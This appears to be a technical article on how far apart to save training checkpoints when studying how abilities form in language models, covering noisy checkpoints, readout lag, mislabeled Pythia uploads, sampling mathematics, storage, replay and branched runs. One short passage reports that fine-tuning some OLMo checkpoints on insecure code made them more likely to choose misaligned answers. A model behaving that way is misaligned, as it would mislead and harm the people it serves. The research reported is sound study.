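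Such swings can make two abilities that emerge together seem to emerge in order. Suppose abilities A and B emerge at the same time, and after that each is visible at each checkpoint with probability one half, independently of the other. They will first appear at different checkpoints two thirds of the time, and each is equally likely to seem first. Real swings may not be independent, but finding A without B at one checkpoint is evidence that A formed first only if B had not appeared earlier and then disappeared.

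For induction early in training, that assumption is plausible but not guaranteed. Howe found that the smallest Pythia model later lost part of its induction, as its score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens, or about step 32,000. Howe also abandoned a rule that dated an ability by when it reached half its maximum, because one unusual late checkpoint had distorted the maximum. Michaelov and colleagues traced the wide uncertainty at the end of one group of GPT-2 runs to a single checkpoint. Bayazit and colleagues found that a feature that responds to the word "man" had 52% of its total effect at step 512, 1% at step 2,000 and 46% at the end. Three checkpoints are too few to distinguish a brief dip at step 2,000 from an absence lasting many thousands of steps.

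The swings also affect safety research. Wen and colleagues trained different OLMo 3 checkpoints on insecure code, which can make a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Some checkpoints became more likely to choose misaligned answers, while others became slightly safer. A result from one checkpoint may therefore not hold for its neighbours.

### When the output layer lags behind

A model can also learn something before its outputs show it. The last part of a language model is the readout, a matrix with one row for each token. To score token $v$, the model multiplies its final internal state $h$ by that token's row $w_v$, so the score is $\ell_v = h \cdot w_v$. If the state has become $h'$ and the row $w_v'$ by the next checkpoint, the score has changed by

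$$(h' - h)\cdot w_v \;+\; h'\cdot (w_v' - w_v).$$

The first term comes from the change in the internal state, with the readout held at its old values, and the second from the change in the readout. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that output scores alone can't distinguish the two terms.

By step 512, a probe could tell almost perfectly from Pythia 6.9B's internal state whether the subject of a simple sentence was singular or plural, but the model's own choice between "is" and "are" was still no better than guessing. The readout in Pythia changed most between step 512 and about step 1,600. In OLMo 2 7B, it developed later and more gradually, with a peak between steps 9,000 and 28,000 that was not clearly distinguishable from chance.

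He and colleagues tested whether the speed of the readout matters by training models that differed only in the readout's step size. With a quarter of the normal step size, the outputs caught up with the probe by step 2,048, compared with step 1,024 or earlier in the other runs. The final losses were almost the same. The experiment used one run per setting and models of only 31 million weights, but it shows that changing the readout's step size can shift when an ability appears without much effect on the finished model.

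This creates a problem whenever a study dates one event from internal values and another from outputs. The internal event may seem earlier only because the readout is slow. A slow readout can't explain the order in Howe's Pythia analysis, because Howe measured the induction heads' attention directly and it was also missing at step 512. For OLMo 2, Howe reports the ability only through its effect on outputs, so a slow readout could account for some of the apparent lead.

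The readout is a less likely explanation for the slow outputs in Xun's study, because those outputs kept improving for tens of thousands of steps after the main reorganization of Pythia's readout. He and colleagues also found that after this reorganization, a model's own readout, or one from a neighbouring checkpoint, usually decodes its internal state best.

### Different step labels, identical weights

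All of these analyses rely on correct checkpoint labels, but some labels for the Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights are wrong. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, a 2026 blog post, compares five generations of uploads of this model.

| Upload | Trained on the full text collection | Trained with duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | No problem found | No problem found |
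| Third | Final weights of an earlier upload at every step | Final weights of an earlier upload at every step |
| Fourth | The same weights at every step | No problem found |
| Fifth | Depends on the file format | No problem found |

In the fifth upload, two file formats contain the same weights at every step. In a third format, the weights change between steps, but they are copies from the run with duplicates removed. Xun found the fault independently by comparing file hashes, and switched to a version that passed this check. Xun also cites a user's report of identical early checkpoints in the project's code repository.

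If all the files contain the same trained weights, every measurement will be the same at every checkpoint. An ability will seem complete at the first checkpoint, even if that is step 0, and no quantity will seem to lead another. A real ability that developed before the first checkpoint would look the same. Mixing correct and faulty files could create a sudden jump or reverse the apparent order of two changes.

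The copies from the other run cause a different error, because they have the right training steps but come from the wrong run. Someone comparing the two versions of the model would find perfect agreement and might take it as a successful replication, when they had measured the same weights twice. Comparing fingerprints within one run would not reveal this, so researchers also need to compare files across runs. According to the blog post, EleutherAI is fixing the files, so the download date can matter.

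A checkpoint can also have the correct weights but a misleading label. Pythia Paths reports that three models in an early version of the suite used batches of about four million tokens, twice the later size, and that their step labels were doubled to match the number of tokens seen. In those runs, the checkpoint labeled "step 1,000" comes from the 500th update. These labels can be used to compare amounts of training data, but not to measure how many updates pass before one change affects another.

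### Training the missing steps again

Researchers can sometimes fill a gap between public checkpoints by repeating part of the training. *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* (teys7007) does this for a task in which a model must work out who receives an object. Small Pythia models do worse than chance on this task for a time, but public checkpoints 1,000 steps apart are too coarse to show this period clearly. The new run saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, and performance was lowest at step 2,850. Because this is a separate run, the low point in the original may not fall at exactly the same step.

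Retraining from the original starting weights may not reproduce the original run either. The blog post on Pythia 2.8B also describes retraining the 70-million-weight model from its published step-0 checkpoint, with the same data. The cosine similarity between the new and published weights (1 means they point in the same direction) fell from 0.9999 at step 128 to 0.990 at step 512 and 0.933 at step 1,000. The rerun used fewer processors than the original, and the resulting rounding differences may have added up.

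Restarting at step 512 would leave less time for the runs to drift apart before step 1,000, but it requires the optimizer's running means as well as the weights. Pythia Paths notes that many of these optimizer files are now public, but nobody has yet shown that they reproduce even the next step exactly. A researcher who reruns training from step 512 can at least compare the new checkpoint at step 1,000 with the published one. If the head scores and the copying advantage match there, the order seen between those steps in the rerun is reasonable evidence about the original run.

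## How often to record for each kind of claim

Someone planning a new run can choose how far apart to space its checkpoints. Showing that one event came before another requires at least one checkpoint between them. Measuring how much earlier it came requires closer spacing. Checkpoint spacing alone can't prove that one event influenced the other, however close it is.

### The chance of separating two events

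Suppose one event comes $L$ steps before another, and the program saves a checkpoint every $D$ steps. If the schedule has no connection with the timing of the events, the chance that a checkpoint falls between them is

$$P(\text{separated}) = \min\left(\frac{L}{D},\, 1\right).$$

Howe's previous-token alarm had a median lead of 975 steps, and Howe's loss rule had a median lead of 50 steps. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, a researcher would see a 975-step lead 97.5% of the time and a 50-step lead 5% of the time.

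Repeated runs can partly make up for wide gaps between checkpoints. With checkpoints every 1,000 steps, a 50-step lead looks like zero in 95% of runs and like 1,000 steps in the other 5%, which averages to 50. The average over 100 runs would have a standard error of about 22 steps. This works only if the timing of the events relative to the checkpoints varies between runs. If the jump falls in the same gap in every run, as it did in the five Pythia runs, the extra runs add no information about the lead.

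Some schedules multiply the step number by a constant factor $r$ instead of adding a constant. For events at steps $a$ and $b$, the chance is then

$$P(\text{separated}) = \min\left(\frac{\ln(b/a)}{\ln r},\, 1\right).$$

In Howe's runs, induction typically came at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm. Saving checkpoints at doubling steps would separate events this close only about 25% of the time. Spacing them by a factor of 1.19 would always separate such events, and would take only about 70 checkpoints to cover 143,000 steps. In some runs the ratio was as low as 1.11, which would require about 115 checkpoints. Pythia has 154 checkpoints, but 138 of them come after step 5,000, where gaps of 1,000 steps soon become narrower than this purpose requires.

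### How uncertain a measured lead is

A measured lead can be wrong by up to one checkpoint interval $D$ in either direction. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, a lead that looks like 2,000 steps could be anything from 1,000 to 3,000. If each event is equally likely to fall anywhere in its interval, the error has a standard deviation of $D/\sqrt6$, or about 41% of $D$.

Measurement noise adds to this. If a score rises by $s$ per step near its threshold and has noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise shifts the crossing by roughly $\sigma/s$ steps. With independent noise in A and B, the lead then has a standard deviation of about

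$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2}{6} + \left(\frac{\sigma_A}{s_A}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\sigma_B}{s_B}\right)^2}.$$

If noise blurs each crossing by 50 steps, this gives 414 steps for checkpoints 1,000 steps apart and 71 steps for checkpoints 25 steps apart. Saving checkpoints more often than every 25 steps would hardly help, but testing each one on more examples would.

Very frequent measurement can even make timing estimates worse, because a noisy score gets more chances to cross its threshold too early. If a score has 50 steps of blur and independent noise at every step, and a program checks it at every step, the first value above the threshold typically appears about 90 steps too early. A noiseless quantity with the same true crossing time would then seem to cross later. Requiring two consecutive values above the threshold, as Howe does for induction, cuts the bias to about 40 steps in this example.

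### What each claim needs

The table lists a suitable record for each kind of claim. Entries in italics are judgements, and the others follow from the derivations. "Response time" means the number of steps before a shock to one quantity has its largest effect on the other.

| Claim | Spacing | Snapshot or average | Runs | What remains unproved with every step logged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A was present before B | No wider than the gap between the events | Snapshots | One for that run; *ten or more for a general claim* | That A has any effect on B |
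| A leads B by $L$ steps | $L/10$ for an error of at most 10% | Snapshots | One for that run; *ten or more for a typical lead* | That other thresholds would give the same lead |
| A influences B, and not the reverse | *A fifth of the response time* | Snapshots from the same point in the step | *Ten or more, with interventions on A and on B* | That no unrecorded quantity drives both, unless the interventions rule it out |
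| A and B feed back on each other | *A fifth of the faster response time* | Snapshots from the same point in the step | *Ten or more, with interventions on A and on B* | That the feedback doesn't come from memory missing from the log |
| A has no effect on B | *A fifth of the fastest response to rule out* | Snapshots | Enough pairs to exclude any effect that would matter | That smaller effects, or effects at other stages of training, are absent |
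| An intervention changes B | One measurement at the chosen end point; *a fifth of the response time to follow the effect* | Snapshots, or averages over identical windows | *Ten or more pairs* | That another way of changing the same quantity would do the same |

The suggested spacing of one fifth of the response time comes from the earlier example, in which X drives Y with strength 0.1 and both keep 90% of their value per step. A shock to X has its largest effect on Y after 9 to 10 steps. In a run of fixed length, recording every second step keeps 88% of the evidence, compared with 57% for every fifth step and 26% for every tenth. A researcher with limited storage might accept wider spacing, but quantities that reverse at every step have to be recorded at every step, because their response time is a single step.

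Snapshots suit most of these claims because averages blur the order of events. Each snapshot still needs a low-noise measurement, preferably on the same examples each time. A long average is acceptable for comparing two copies of a run at the end of an experiment, since both are averaged over the same window.

The number of runs limits how general a claim can be. If A comes before B in all of $n$ independent runs, the true rate of exceptions could still be as high as $1-0.05^{1/n}$ at 95% confidence. That bound is 45% for five runs, 26% for ten and 10% for thirty. The same limit applies to false alarms. Howe requires at least five runs in which the ability never appears in both the fitting and testing sets of every split. Five such runs without an alarm are reassuring, but the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 45%.

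### Whether a causal Nyquist rate can exist

Engineers can reconstruct a signal exactly if they sample it at more than twice its highest frequency, a threshold called the Nyquist rate. Butler and colleagues ask whether causal inference has a similar minimum sampling rate.

They suggest looking at the mechanism between cause and effect instead of the signals. In a linear system, the mechanism acts as a filter that passes some frequencies and weakens others. If it passes nothing above a certain frequency, that frequency could set the minimum sampling rate. But a high-pass filter, which lets fast fluctuations through and blocks slow ones, has no such upper limit. They add that sampling too slowly to reconstruct a signal may not always harm causal inference. They therefore leave open whether a useful causal Nyquist rate exists.

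No spacing wider than one step works for every system, because two quantities that drive only each other can look unconnected when recorded every second step. For some systems, though, records $k$ steps apart are enough to recover every one-step influence, given unlimited data. This is possible if a first-order vector autoregression fully describes the recorded quantities, its matrix $A$ has an inverse, every cycle lasts longer than $2k$ steps, and the analyst knows that these conditions hold. $A$ is then the only $k$-th root of $A^k$ whose cycles all last longer than $2k$ steps.

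The slow three-quantity loop, with self-memory of 0.9 and links of 0.05, has a cycle of about 127 steps. Its limit is half that, between 63 and 64 steps, which is where the reversed arrows became stronger than the true ones. The random choice of batches adds fluctuations at the highest possible frequency, but it doesn't affect this limit because the limit depends only on the system's own cycles.

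This limit is too loose for practical use, because the forward and reversed arrows in that loop are already almost equally strong at a spacing of 50 steps. A researcher also can't use a sparse record to check that the system has no short cycles. If the log omits some of the system's memory, the first-order model fails and the result no longer applies.

Choosing a spacing depends on a rough idea of the delay between cause and effect. In a brain study that Butler and colleagues cite, experts expected a delay of about 8 milliseconds between two regions recorded every millisecond. The estimated influence was strongest when the model used about eight past values, and weaker with many fewer or many more. Nobody has a comparable expectation for most pairs of quantities in training, but a short stretch of dense recording can provide one.

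### Storage and saving time

Saving 7 billion weights at two bytes each takes 14 gigabytes. Saving them at each of 143,000 steps would take about 2 petabytes, compared with 2.2 terabytes for 154 checkpoints. Logging 1,000 four-byte numbers at every step would take only about 0.6 gigabytes.

Checkpoints for restarting a run are larger, because they include the optimizer's two running means. If a program stores those means and a copy of the weights at four bytes per number, each checkpoint takes 84 gigabytes, and 154 of them take about 13 terabytes.

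Saving also takes time. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) estimates that each save in a training project on 504 GPUs took 18 to 31.7 seconds. This added less than 0.6% to the training time because the saves were far apart. Even after the team shortened the interval in one phase, it was 81.5 minutes. Engineers choose such intervals by weighing the saving time against the work they would lose in a crash, and crashes happened about every 56 hours in this project. An interval that suits crash recovery may be far too long for studying how a circuit forms.

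Several methods make frequent saves more practical. *BitSnap* (2025) stores a complete checkpoint and then only the changes from it, and reports compressing the weights of GPT models 16-fold. At that rate, the weights from all 143,000 checkpoints of the 7-billion-weight model would still take about 125 terabytes. It compresses the optimizer's numbers only 2-fold, by replacing them with a limited set of similar values. These approximations are good enough for resuming a run after a crash, but they prevent an exact replay.

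*Optimizing Frequent Checkpointing via Low-Cost Differential for Distributed Training Systems* (2025) describes a method that reuses the compressed gradients some training programs already produce. With a small GPT-2 model, the method could save after every iteration at all the compression settings tested. With a larger GPT-2, it could save only every two iterations at the weakest compression. This makes complete records practical for some small models, but only in runs that already compress their gradients.

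Computing the measurements during training takes far less storage than saving the weights for later, because a program can run a small induction test every few steps and store only the score. However, the researcher has to choose the measurements in advance, and each test uses computing time. Logging the step size, an identifier for each batch and summaries of the optimizer's running means also helps account for the common causes and missing memory that made influences hard to infer in the earlier examples.

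### Bursts of dense saving

With room for 1,000 checkpoints, a researcher could save one every 143 steps or ten bursts of 100 consecutive steps. Either choice takes 14 terabytes for the 7-billion-weight model. In the example where a shock to X affects Y most after 9 to 10 steps, the evenly spaced checkpoints contain practically no evidence about the direction of influence. The bursts contain 990 pairs of neighbouring steps, and multiplying the Granger strength by this number gives about 43. A test on such pairs involves only one coefficient, so if there were no influence, the product would average about 1 and exceed 4 only about 5% of the time.

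Bursts work well for studying influences that operate throughout a stretch of training. They would probably miss a single event, because ten randomly placed bursts cover only 0.7% of the run. Within a 100-step burst, a long-lasting change also looks like a steady drift. To find when a circuit forms, it would be better to spread the 1,000 checkpoints across the run, with most of them where earlier runs suggest the circuit will form.

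A few early bursts can also show how quickly quantities respond to one another, which helps in choosing the spacing for the rest of the run. Response times can change during training, so one burst at the start isn't enough.

### Saving when something changes

A program can also start saving checkpoints more often when a logged quantity changes. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a system that checks the recent loss at every iteration of a large training run. When a severe spike persists, the system returns to the last complete checkpoint and restarts training. An analyst needs to know where these restarts happened, because the steps after a restart continue from that checkpoint rather than from the steps logged just before the restart.

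For causal questions, the steps before the trigger usually matter most, and saving only after it would miss them. A program can avoid this by keeping recent checkpoints and deleting older ones unless the trigger fires. *Sequential Changepoint Detection in Neural Networks with Checkpoints* (2020) describes a similar method that keeps a checkpoint for a set number of iterations, uses it to test whether the data have changed since, and then deletes it. Keeping every tenth step of the last 1,000 would take a constant 1.4 terabytes for the 7-billion-weight model, although the program would still spend time on every save.

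*LayerCheck* (2026) saves each layer separately, once that layer's weights have changed enough. On average, this needed about 1/17 as much storage as the gradient-based method. But it can save different layers at different steps, so a network assembled from the latest copy of each layer may not match the real network at any point in training. If a circuit spans several layers, measuring it in the assembled network could give a misleading score.

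Triggers can also miss the event. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) ran three standard change detectors on signals from networks trained without labels. Some of these networks gradually lost useful information. Even the best combinations of detector and signal, chosen with hindsight, raised an alarm within ten epochs of onset in only 9 of 26 declines. They also raised alarms in some runs without a decline.

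The choice of trigger can also bias the conclusions. If changes in A trigger dense saving, the record will show in detail what B did after A changed, but little about cases where B changed first or changed alone. Letting a change in either quantity trigger dense saving reduces this bias. Also saving on a regular schedule records some of the periods when neither quantity triggers it.

### Replaying the skipped steps

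If a checkpoint contains everything that determines the next step, a researcher can run the same batches again later and measure anything at any step in the gap. Replaying 1,000 steps of a 143,000-step run takes only 0.7% of the run's computation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses this method to audit fine-tuning. Its system saves storage by keeping occasional checkpoints and recomputing the steps between them, but for layers that don't recompute exactly, it can store every step.

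Exact replay is difficult because GPUs add many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary. Computers round after each addition, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes rebuilding the pretraining of public models with their exact initial weights and data order. Two rebuilt runs of a model with 150 million weights used the same seed, but still differed from each other by about as much as one of them differed from the released model.

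Tiny differences can have large effects. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) changed one randomly chosen weight to the next number the computer could represent. This made the finished models vary as much as other sources of randomness did.

The effect of a small perturbation depends on when it happens. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied an image classifier, perturbed the copy slightly, and trained both networks on identical batches. Changing a single weight at the start of training made the final networks so different that the loss rose steeply along the straight line between their weights. Perturbations of the same size had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training. In a run as long as Pythia's, 0.5% is about 700 steps, close to when induction forms, but nobody has shown that language models become stable on the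 same schedule.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) shows that exact replay is possible for a language model with 1.6 billion weights. The training software fixes the order of every addition, makes each random number depend only on the seed and its position, and keeps the data order the same on any number of machines. The release includes a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's state, for every step. Anyone can replay a single step on an ordinary computer and check that the result matches exactly.

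This took about five times as much computation as optimized standard software, and calculating the hashes added about 6 seconds per step. At the speed measured on one machine with eight GPUs, filling a 100-step gap would take about three hours. The released run would be unusually good for testing causal methods because researchers can recover the skipped steps exactly instead of estimating them.

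A replay that doesn't match the original run exactly can still be useful. A researcher could replay the same gap between checkpoints several times and check whether two events always happen in the same order. If they do, small rounding differences probably don't determine the order.

### Branched runs

A checkpoint can also serve as the starting point for an experiment like Lee's, in which a changed copy and an unchanged one train on the same batches. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, propose repeating this with several seeds and averaging the difference in the outcome $M$ over the $S$ pairs:

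$$\widehat{\text{effect}} = \frac1S \sum_{j=1}^{S}\left(M_j^{\text{changed}} - M_j^{\text{control}}\right).$$

Saving the complete state at the branch, including the optimizer's running averages and the position in the data, helps ensure that the copies differ only in the intended change. If some randomness remains, repeated runs with the same settings show how much difference that randomness alone makes.

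The length of the intervention also matters. To test the effect of the optimizer's memory, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis suggest intervening for one to two half-lives, where the half-life is $\ln 0.5/\ln\beta$. At the usual settings, that is about 7 steps for AdamW's running mean of the gradient and about 700 for its running mean of the squared gradient. A brief push to the weights therefore keeps affecting these running means long after it ends. This is part of the push's total effect, so the total effect doesn't come only from the new value of X.

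If training is very sensitive early on, almost any push will change the outcome, so the pushed copy could differ greatly from an untouched one even if X has no special role. To check for this, other copies need pushes of the same size that leave X unchanged. Random pushes are a weak control because Kwok and colleagues found that networks were less sensitive to random perturbations than to ones that followed the gradient of a batch. Pushes along ordinary gradients, adjusted to leave X unchanged, would be a fairer comparison.

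Donaghy and colleagues used a simpler kind of intervention to find the cause of an instability. After about 2,000 steps in one run, the gradient norm of the first block of layers exceeded 1,000 while the other blocks trained normally. They replaced suspected components one at a time. Changing the attention code, the data sampler or the learning rate didn't help, but replacing the layers that stored weights as 8-bit integers removed the instability. They traced it to the rule that set the rounding scale for those weights. Logging the gradient norm more often would have shown when the instability began, but couldn't have shown which component caused it.

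A statistically insignificant result is not enough to show that an intervention has *no* effect. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis recommend choosing in advance the smallest effect that would matter, then testing whether the data exclude anything larger. Suppose the difference in induction time between two copies varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 200 steps. Using the usual test at the 5% level, ten pairs with an average difference of zero would exclude delays or advances of more than about 116 steps, but a 50-step effect would still be quite possible.

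To measure the effect of a whole training stage, researchers can skip that stage and continue with the next. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define the stage's effect as the difference between the final model and the one that would have resulted without that stage's updates. They also estimate this effect without retraining, by calculating how each update would carry through all the later ones. The estimate treats the effects of changes as approximately linear and uses the curvature of the loss at every later step, which sparse checkpoints alone don't provide.

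### Thinning and shifting an existing record

Researchers with a finished record can test how strongly their conclusion depends on its spacing:

1. Keep every second value, then every fifth and every tenth, and repeat the whole analysis each time, including the choice of thresholds and past values.
2. For each spacing, repeat the analysis from every possible starting point. Keeping every tenth value gives ten different records.
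3. Run the same analysis on unbroken stretches of the original record with as many values as the thinned ones. If a result disappears there too, the cause may be too few values and not the wider spacing.
4. Shift one series by one entry relative to the other, and replace snapshots with averages where possible. If the direction reverses, the conclusion depends on details of the logging.

Howe's records are probably 25 steps apart, so thinning them to one every 1,000 steps would give 40 possible starting points. A 975-step lead would remain visible from 39 of those starting points, and a 50-step lead from two. All 40 results come from the same run, so they don't count as independent confirmation.

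To compare checkpoint spacings, Honarvar recalculated the directions of weight change at every spacing and ranked them again by their effects at the same five points in training. Reusing the ranking from the densely spaced checkpoints would have hidden part of the effect of wider spacing.

A conclusion that changes under thinning is suspect, but it may still be wrong even if it stays the same. Thinning can't reveal changes too fast for the original record to capture, separate values that the log has already averaged, or identify a common cause that nobody recorded.

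The earlier example with an overshooting Y shows that a stable result can be misleading. X raises Y by 1 at each step, but in a record of every second step it appears to lower Y by 0.3. When that record is thinned to every fourth step, the apparent effect is −0.27, and at every sixth step it is −0.19. Any further thinning also leaves an even number of steps between values, so the sign stays negative. Shifting the starting point wouldn't reveal the mistake, but recording a short burst of consecutive steps would, because it would show the positive effect directly.
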